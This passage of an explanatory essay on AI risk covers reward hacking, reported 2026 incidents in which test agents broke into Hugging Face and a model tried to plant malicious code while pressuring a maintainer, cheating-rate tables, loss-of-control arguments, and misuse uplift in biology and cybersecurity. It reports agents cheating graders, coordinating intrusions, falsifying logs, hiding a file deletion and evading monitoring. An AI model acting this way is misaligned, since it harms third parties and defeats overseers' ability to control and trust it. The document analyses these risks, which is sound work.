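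Neither argument comes with a reliable estimate of probability. Researchers can still watch for parts of the process, such as a falling share of tax revenue from wages or a rising number of essential services that share one supplier. If these trends failed to appear as AI took over more work, both arguments would be weaker, though their appearance would not prove that catastrophe was coming.

### Visible effects with uncertain causes

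Systemic effects are often easy to see but hard to attribute to AI. Researchers can count arXiv submissions or young people hired, but estimating what those numbers would have been without AI is much harder, because they can't observe the same country without it.

Economists usually look for a comparison group instead. Suppose youth hiring falls by 12% in jobs exposed to AI and by 8% in other jobs. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, AI reduced hiring in exposed jobs by four percentage points. But graduates who can't find office work may take jobs in shops and restaurants that would have gone to other young people. AI would have harmed those people too, but the estimate wouldn't include them. If exposed industries were already shrinking for another reason, the estimate would overstate AI's effect.

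The problem gets worse as AI spreads, since fewer unaffected firms and occupations remain for comparison. Institutions can preserve a comparison by introducing changes in stages. If arXiv had applied its cap to a random half of its subject categories in October and to the rest a few months later, it would have learned far more about whether the cap worked. Similarly, employers could give AI tools to some offices before others and test what staff in each can still do without them.

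## How accidents change when systems pursue goals on their own

In July 2025 a programming agent destroyed a user's files because it had not detected that an earlier command had failed. A year later, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and many of them wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task. Both events were accidents because no human intended them, but the file loss resulted from a mistake, whereas the break-in was a case of misalignment.

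As systems become more capable, misalignment is likely to account for a growing share of accidents. This is partly true by definition, since a system that better understands the effects of its actions has fewer ways to cause harm unknowingly. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues also expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misalignment or misuse. They reason that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes rare, and should work about as well on mistakes by AI.

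That is plausible for a system whose developers have tested it in conditions like those it will face. It is less reassuring for agents that act faster than anyone can check, or for a fault that thousands of copies of a system share.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

An AI system pursues a goal if its actions tend towards the same result even when something blocks the obvious route. It doesn't need feelings or consciousness to do this.

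Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader can reward only what it can measure. For example, it may check whether a program passes ten tests, although the developer wants a program that works. An agent that passes the tests without writing a working program still gets the full reward. Researchers call this reward hacking.

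Training can make a rare shortcut common. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 10% of the time, attempts that cheat pass 60% of the time, and the agent at first cheats in 1% of attempts. As a simplification, assume that in each new round the agent uses each method in proportion to the rewards that method earned in the round before. An attempt that cheats is six times as likely to earn a reward, so the ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows sixfold each round.

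| Rounds of training | Cheating attempts : honest attempts | Share of attempts that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 6 : 99 | 6% |
| 2 | 36 : 99 | 27% |
| 3 | 216 : 99 | 69% |
| 4 | 1,296 : 99 | 93% |

Real training changes behaviour more gradually, and developers fix many of the flaws they find in their graders. But if a task is impossible, honest attempts never pass, so the agent can get rewards only by cheating.

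An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when its grader works perfectly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, the researchers could not tell from the agent's score which of the two it had learned.

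The goal may even be the reward itself. To test for this, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the 60-percentage-point gap would measure how far the model favoured the graders' preferred style over the leadership's.

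They ran this test on several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. In a separate example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. These results show that reinforcement learning can create this tendency, but not how often it remains after the safety training that finished products go through.

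Cheating learned in training can also lead to more harmful behaviour. In Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), researchers trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model then carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or any pursuit of reward beyond the current task, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that cheating produces a system with long-term plans of its own.

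### What time, resources and copies add

A weak agent that has learned to cheat has few ways of doing it. A more capable agent can find ways that its developers never considered, and a longer time limit lets it try more of them. The developers have to block them all, because the agent can still cheat if one is left open.

Some steps are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Money, computing power and access to other systems also help with most goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with different goals would converge on the same means, or instruments.

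A system will not necessarily do what the argument shows would be useful to it. It might never notice the advantage, or training might have taught it to accept being switched off. An agent with a five-minute task also has little to gain from resources that take a week to acquire.

Copying changes the risk in another way. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of abusing their access to its systems. It should expect about ten abusers, and more than 25 would be extraordinary. Now suppose it runs 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model is disposed to abuse its access. The expected number is still ten, but the likely outcomes are none or all 1,000. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is about 32 times as large:

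1,000 people: √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

1,000 copies: 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5

Copies of a system can also share a mistake, as driverless cars do when the same roadworks mislead them all. A disposition, such as a tendency to cheat, is harder to deal with because it persists. If one way of cheating is blocked, the agent will look for another, whereas an agent that has misread a file may get it right on the next attempt.

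Running many agents also makes unlikely discoveries likely. If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past a barrier, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents working independently succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so the real figure would be lower. But if the agents can communicate, one that succeeds can share its method with all the others.

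*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, using 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% cheated.

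The cheating also carried over to new work. On a new problem with no teammates' answers to copy, the share of agents that cheated was 70% among those that had previously seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% among those that had seen nothing. A company that catches one agent cheating may therefore need to find out which other agents saw its work.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

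*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

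Much of the trouble began with tasks that had no proper solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task outside it.

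Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. Many news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce them within hours of making contact. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage. OpenAI was not checking how the answers were obtained, and the agents could have received full marks by handing in the ones they already had.

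The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least one agent refused, calling another agent's conduct malicious in reasoning quoted in a forum copy of the investigation.

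Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, which is odd behaviour for a system that pursues only a high score. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to cooperate in certain situations, so they may have extended this useful behaviour to a situation where it was inappropriate.

OpenAI was slow to learn what had happened. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. As a customer, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. The company admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and it says it is strengthening the isolation of models under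 test. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. California later sued the company.

Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Most were far too long to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They also found that the agents under test had falsified entries in at least 7% of the records, though apparently only as small experiments.

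The investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. One forum reader called these terms "extremely restrictive" and argued for the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators have. The investigation is strong evidence of what the agents did and reasonable evidence of what they were trying to achieve. It can't explain why training produced agents like these, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

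### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A second incident came to light the same month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test gave agents access to the open internet and ran with some safety filters switched off.

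AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Out-Law, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*). In the most serious instance, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It also invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AISI knows of no resulting harm.

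Here, too, the agents faced tasks with no apparent solution, this time because AISI had set up the tasks wrongly. According to Cyber Daily, a security news site, the testers had not thought that models trained to behave well needed to be told to avoid manipulating people, so they gave no such instruction.

The model might have attacked the project by mistake, thinking it was part of the exercise. AISI tested this possibility by replaying the scenario, as reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate at which it attacked. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that the attack would be harmful. The model may not have believed what it was told about the target. If it did, it attacked despite knowing that the target was a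 real and unrelated person, so misalignment is a better description than mistake.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because their behaviour had improved, because they suspected a test, or both.

Both July incidents happened in hacking tests, with weaker safeguards than a public product would have. This limits what we can learn from them about an agent that books train tickets. The impossible tasks were less unusual, since people often ask for things that can't be done, such as a report based on records that no longer exist.

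### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published comparable cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
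|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan counts both crossing a boundary like this and fooling a scorer as cheating, so some of the cases it counts may be mistakes by the agent.

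The order of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it an interest in the subject, but it says it pays for the public tests itself.

Google's older model cheats almost eight times as often as its newer one, which counts against the idea that more capable systems must cheat more. But according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI has warned that even a constant rate could do more harm as models become more capable, because they may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. For example, if the rate fell from 8% to 0.8% while the average damage per incident rose twentyfold, the expected harm would double.

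A rate measured on known kinds of cheating may also miss new ones. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model at the top of the table, scored 0.0% on a test that closely imitated the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt was not encouraged that specific bad behaviours had gone from common to almost absent in one generation. A developer that knows which behaviour to look for can train it away without removing the underlying tendency. OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

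### From cheating to loss of control

Some researchers regard these incidents as early signs of a much larger danger. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. Training sometimes gives systems goals that their developers did not intend.
2. Some of these systems will seek resources and resist interference, because both help them to reach their goals.
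3. They will become capable enough to succeed despite people's efforts to stop them.
4. People will then be unable to take back control.

There is good evidence that training can produce unintended goals, but the goals researchers have observed mostly concern the task at hand. An agent that pursues a high score on one exercise has no goal left when the exercise ends, unless training has also given it a broader one.

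The evidence on whether AI systems seek resources and resist interference is mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acquired access, information and helpers that nobody had told them to acquire. But Anthropic's deliberately corrupted model showed no sign of self-preservation, and some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chances for the group. The group's work could still continue after an agent's time ran out. One agent with little time left passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more time, and the newcomer then directed much of the work. A group of agents might therefore resist interference even if no single agent tried to protect itself.

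The break-in is mixed evidence on whether agents could overcome people's efforts to stop them. OpenAI did not know for a week what its agents had done, but Hugging Face shut them out, and by then the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer. Cotra calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable six months later. Defenders will also have better AI, but they must realize in time that they need it.

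The claim that people could not take back control has the least evidence. A system that escaped control for good would have to keep running, either because nobody could switch it off, perhaps after it copied its parameters to other computers and paid for their use, or because people depended on it so heavily that they were unwilling to. Neither happened in July. The attack faded largely because many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

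In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. The July attacks are consistent with that judgment, because people regained control, but they show that agents could already sustain a joint project for days and break into a well-defended company. The systems of December 2026 are more capable still. Nobody has measured how much more capable a system would have to be to avoid being shut down.

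One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last one. An incident can only serve as a warning if someone notices it, and later agents may be better at avoiding notice. Even if most systems behave well, the danger may depend on the least careful developer, because the cheating rates Gray Swan found differ widely between systems.

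### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They argue that loss of control requires the power to act on the world as well as high ability, and that people can decide how much of that power to grant a system.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations don't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system with such poor judgment would never be put in charge of a factory. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after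 release. They also trust outside controls, such as audits, monitoring and limited access, more than the system's own good behaviour.

Much of what happened in July fits this account. Familiar security failures, including weak isolation and slow monitoring, contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Another company noticed the intrusion and ended it. OpenAI withdrew the model responsible, and its later models cheat less.

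However, these agents were still being tested, and nobody had decided to trust them with anything important. The test itself gave them enough access to attack a real company. If that can happen during testing, a rule that grants power only to proven systems takes effect too late to prevent it.

A good record in small matters is also informative only if the system behaves the same way when more is at stake. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty. Such a system could build an excellent record and then behave differently once it concluded that nobody was grading it. That makes it harder to deal with than the paperclip robot, whose faults are obvious from the start.

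In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied that AI was already spreading faster than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed, partly because people use chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions' approval. An employee who connects an agent to the company's files may skip the trial period that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on.

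Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a testing laboratory is an organisation too, and that the remedy for what happened in July is the kind they recommend: tighter access and better monitoring. Cotra thinks this will not be enough unless developers also learn to train agents that don't try to cheat, under minimum standards that apply to every company. They therefore disagree largely about whether outside controls can improve as fast as the agents do. Future incidents will provide some evidence for the view that AI is a normal technology if developers detect and stop their own agents within minutes, and against it if developers keep learning of break-ins from the victims.

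## How misuse changes when systems supply expert skill

An AI agent that never cheated could still do great harm by helping someone who intends it. The amount of harm depends on what the agent enables that person to do that they could not have done alone.

Severe attacks have been rare partly because few people have both the wish to carry one out and the skill. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, one in a million wants to cause mass death and one in 100,000 knows how. If the wish and the skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is

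100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.001

If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the expected number would rise to one. AI would mainly raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, though it might also encourage more people to try.

The wish to cause mass death and the skill to do it are probably related. Years of scientific training usually bring a career worth keeping and colleagues who might notice odd behavior, so experts may be less likely than other people to want mass death. AI could give the skill to people without that training. Training isn't a perfect safeguard, however. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

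### Aum Shinrikyo

By 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan and a great deal of money, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

In the early 1990s the cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly sprayed what it hoped were biological weapons around Tokyo and near American naval bases. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the attacks seem to have harmed no one, not even the members who accidentally breathed the material in. Police action does not explain the lack of harm. Neighbours complained about a smell and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult had attacked the Tokyo subway.

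Much of what is known about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on interviews with senior members, some on death row. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", as reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Researchers call this tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing something and find hard to write down. But Danzig thought that a properly trained person could make chemical weapons by following a recipe. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin, and released it in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

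Bleek warns against generalising from one very strange case. The cult's leaders lost interest quickly, neglected technical problems and produced tonnes of material without evidence that it was dangerous. A more careful group might do better with the same money, and an AI adviser could have pointed out some of the mistakes. But Bleek thinks several other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult even if it had started with the right material.

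### Biology at a computer and in a laboratory

Studies of uplift in biology give volunteers harmless tasks that require some of the skills needed to make a weapon. Researchers usually compare volunteers who have AI with volunteers who have only the internet.

Most of these studies involve work at a computer. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts wrote a protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for a virology procedure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a complete virology protocol with help from its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested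 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks.

| Study | Participants and task | Comparison | Result | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Non-experts writing a protocol | Internet only | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, eight sets of computer tasks | Internet only | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer | 2.63 to 6.87 |
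| Anthropic | 22 biologists writing a protocol | An earlier Claude model | 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, against 6.6 | – |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices doing laboratory work | Internet only | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 0.24 to 2.62 times as likely |

Odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so an odds ratio can make a change in the success rate look larger than it is. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold.

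Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On most sets, the best AI model scored higher alone than the novices did with its help. AI gave novices no advantage on only one set, where both groups received the key scientific paper. Much of the benefit on the other sets may therefore have come from finding the right information, though faults in that part of the study make this uncertain.

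The advantage almost disappeared in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave participants equipment, materials and goals, but no instructions. One group could use the best models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

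With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

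Small gains at each step could in theory multiply into a large one. If five independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would become about 5.4 times as likely to succeed (1.4^5). But there is little sign of this in the trial, since completing all three core tasks was estimated in the same analysis to be only 1.3 times as likely.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one. The models also made errors that a novice couldn't recognise, including recommending the wrong materials.

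AISI's internal studies are more worrying. Novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gives no success rates. The link between use and success may also arise because persistent people both ask more questions and make more attempts. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success on the one task where they could test for it.

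Complete novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's participants had far more training than that, but none produced a complete protocol, and the company says a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

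A model's answer can be excellent without adding much to what a search engine provides. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with little or no relevant training plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, with or without an unreleased Amazon model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some AI-assisted plans earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons.

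How much help a new model appears to give depends on what it is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's new model with another company's, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet alone. This makes sense for a developer that wants to know what its own release would add. But if every new model gave 10% more help than the last, ten releases could each look harmless while together multiplying the help by about 2.6.

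### The barriers that advice doesn't remove

A person with perfect instructions still needs somewhere to work, equipment, and materials that suppliers and governments monitor. They must avoid poisoning or infecting themselves, produce enough of the weapon, spread it effectively and escape notice throughout. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so their trial can't show how much AI would help with either. Bleek considers spreading a biological agent a serious obstacle in its own right, often overlooked in public discussion.

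AI may weaken some of these barriers. In *ABC-Bench*, a 2026 test of AI agents on biology tasks that also need programming, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. An OpenAI model also wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot followed to complete a standard procedure. Someone using such a robot would need less manual skill, but they would still have to get access to one, and its owner could check what they were making.

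The evidence suggests that by mid-2025 AI had greatly improved novices' written work in biology, but had improved their laboratory work only modestly, if at all. The laboratory trial is more than a year old, and current models are much more capable, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with AI today.

### Why developers added safeguards in 2025

Several developers had to decide how to release new models before most of these results existed. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records this decision for one of them, Claude Opus 4.

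These companies had reason to worry because their models already outperformed experts on many written tests, though they had not shown that the models were dangerous. Trials with people were too small to reassure them. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials had as few as eight to ten participants. If a model enabled one novice in ten to succeed, a trial with ten novices would still have about a 35% chance of recording no successes (0.9^10).

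Leaving out a needed filter is also a much worse error than adding an unnecessary one, because it might contribute to thousands of deaths, while an unnecessary filter inconveniences some biologists and uses computing power. Many developers had already promised stronger protection once a model reached a certain level of ability, and they chose to act as if their models had reached it.

The new safeguards included separate AI systems that monitor conversations in real time and block dangerous answers. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but some took much more work than others. Its experts needed ten minutes to get biological answers from one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. With strong safeguards, misuse thus again requires skill, in this case skill at defeating filters. But someone who finds a way around the filters can share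 the method, and others can use it until the developer blocks it.

In 2026, Anthropic said it was still hard to be confident whether Claude Mythos Preview could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and it applied strong safeguards anyway. It judged that the model could not do the work of a world-leading expert on new weapons. A forum post on a later model, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological), accepts a similar judgment but notes that it may depend on fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no outside check.

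### Why evidence about cyberattacks arrives faster

In computer security, an AI system can run the whole experiment itself. An agent reads a program's code, guesses where a flaw might be, writes an input that should trigger it and runs the program. If the program crashes or releases protected data, the guess was right. Each attempt can take seconds, and thousands of copies can work at once, whereas a single laboratory trial with people took eight weeks. Attackers also face few material barriers, because the finished attack is software.

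The hacking ability of AI models grew very quickly. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level hacking tasks. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

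Within weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers. Many were critical, and every major operating system and web browser had some. The company gave selected partners access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It based this decision on the model's hacking ability and said that its formal safety policy did not require it. Software companies that receive a report of a flaw can test whether it is real, so outsiders don't have to rely on Anthropic's word that the flaws exist.

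The restriction on this level of ability was temporary. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed its Claude Fable models to make such abilities more widely available, with safeguards to limit misuse.

### Attackers and defenders with the same models

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, tested how well defenders could keep up with attackers. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and that PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws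 before they were repaired.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). This is a modest success for the defenders, who found the flaws first and acted quickly. But five days is a short time, and attackers might have broken into sites without being discovered yet.

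Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Suppose a million sites are vulnerable, and every two days half of those still vulnerable install the fix. An attacker who needs ten days to build a working attack will find about 31,000 sites still open. If AI cuts the work to one day, about 707,000 will be open. Defenders can use AI to test and install updates faster, but many hospitals and factories have old machines that they can't easily update.

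Defenders can often see the full source code, and one repair can protect every user who installs it, but an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed. Anthropic is optimistic that AI will eventually favour defenders by finding old flaws and helping programmers write safer software. That seems plausible for a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but less so for software that nobody maintains. Biological defences can't be deployed as quickly as a software update. Even a vaccine that scientists design in days takes much longer to test, manufacture and give to people.

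Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secret, is harder to repair than a single program. A weakness in a widely used method affects every product that relies on it, and someone who has stored encrypted messages may later be able to use the weakness to read them. Anthropic and OpenAI found such weaknesses with AI and told the US government. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) says they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

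Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says that the US National Security Agency asked the companies to halt this research and leave any further work to a small team. The companies' statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Secrecy gives engineers time to replace weak methods, but it also prevents most outside experts from judging how serious the weaknesses are.

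### How access spreads

How long a company's restrictions on a model stay effective depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

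If the cybersecurity gap also applied to Claude Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched its hacking ability in October or November 2026. This estimate is rough because the gap is based on test scores, which may not reflect a model's ability to find flaws in real software. The date may also be too early, because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, and open-weight models are further behind companies' best unreleased models than behind public ones.

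AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when attackers can use it cheaply. A six-month buffer is long enough to repair a well-maintained browser but not to replace the equipment in every hospital. Once an open-weight model has the ability, users can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters. The cost of running a large model many times will still limit some attackers, but it has tended to fall.

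### States, coercion and the seizure of power

Unlike Aum Shinrikyo, states already have experts. What they often lack is enough people, or people who will do as they are told.

Surveillance is the simplest example. If one officer can follow the conversations of 50 people, watching a country of 50 million takes a million officers. If AI read and summarised the conversations, the government would need computing power and a much smaller staff. AI could also help a state coerce its rivals. A government that had secretly broken into another country's power grid and banks could threaten to shut them down, and AI agents might maintain many more such intrusions than human teams could.

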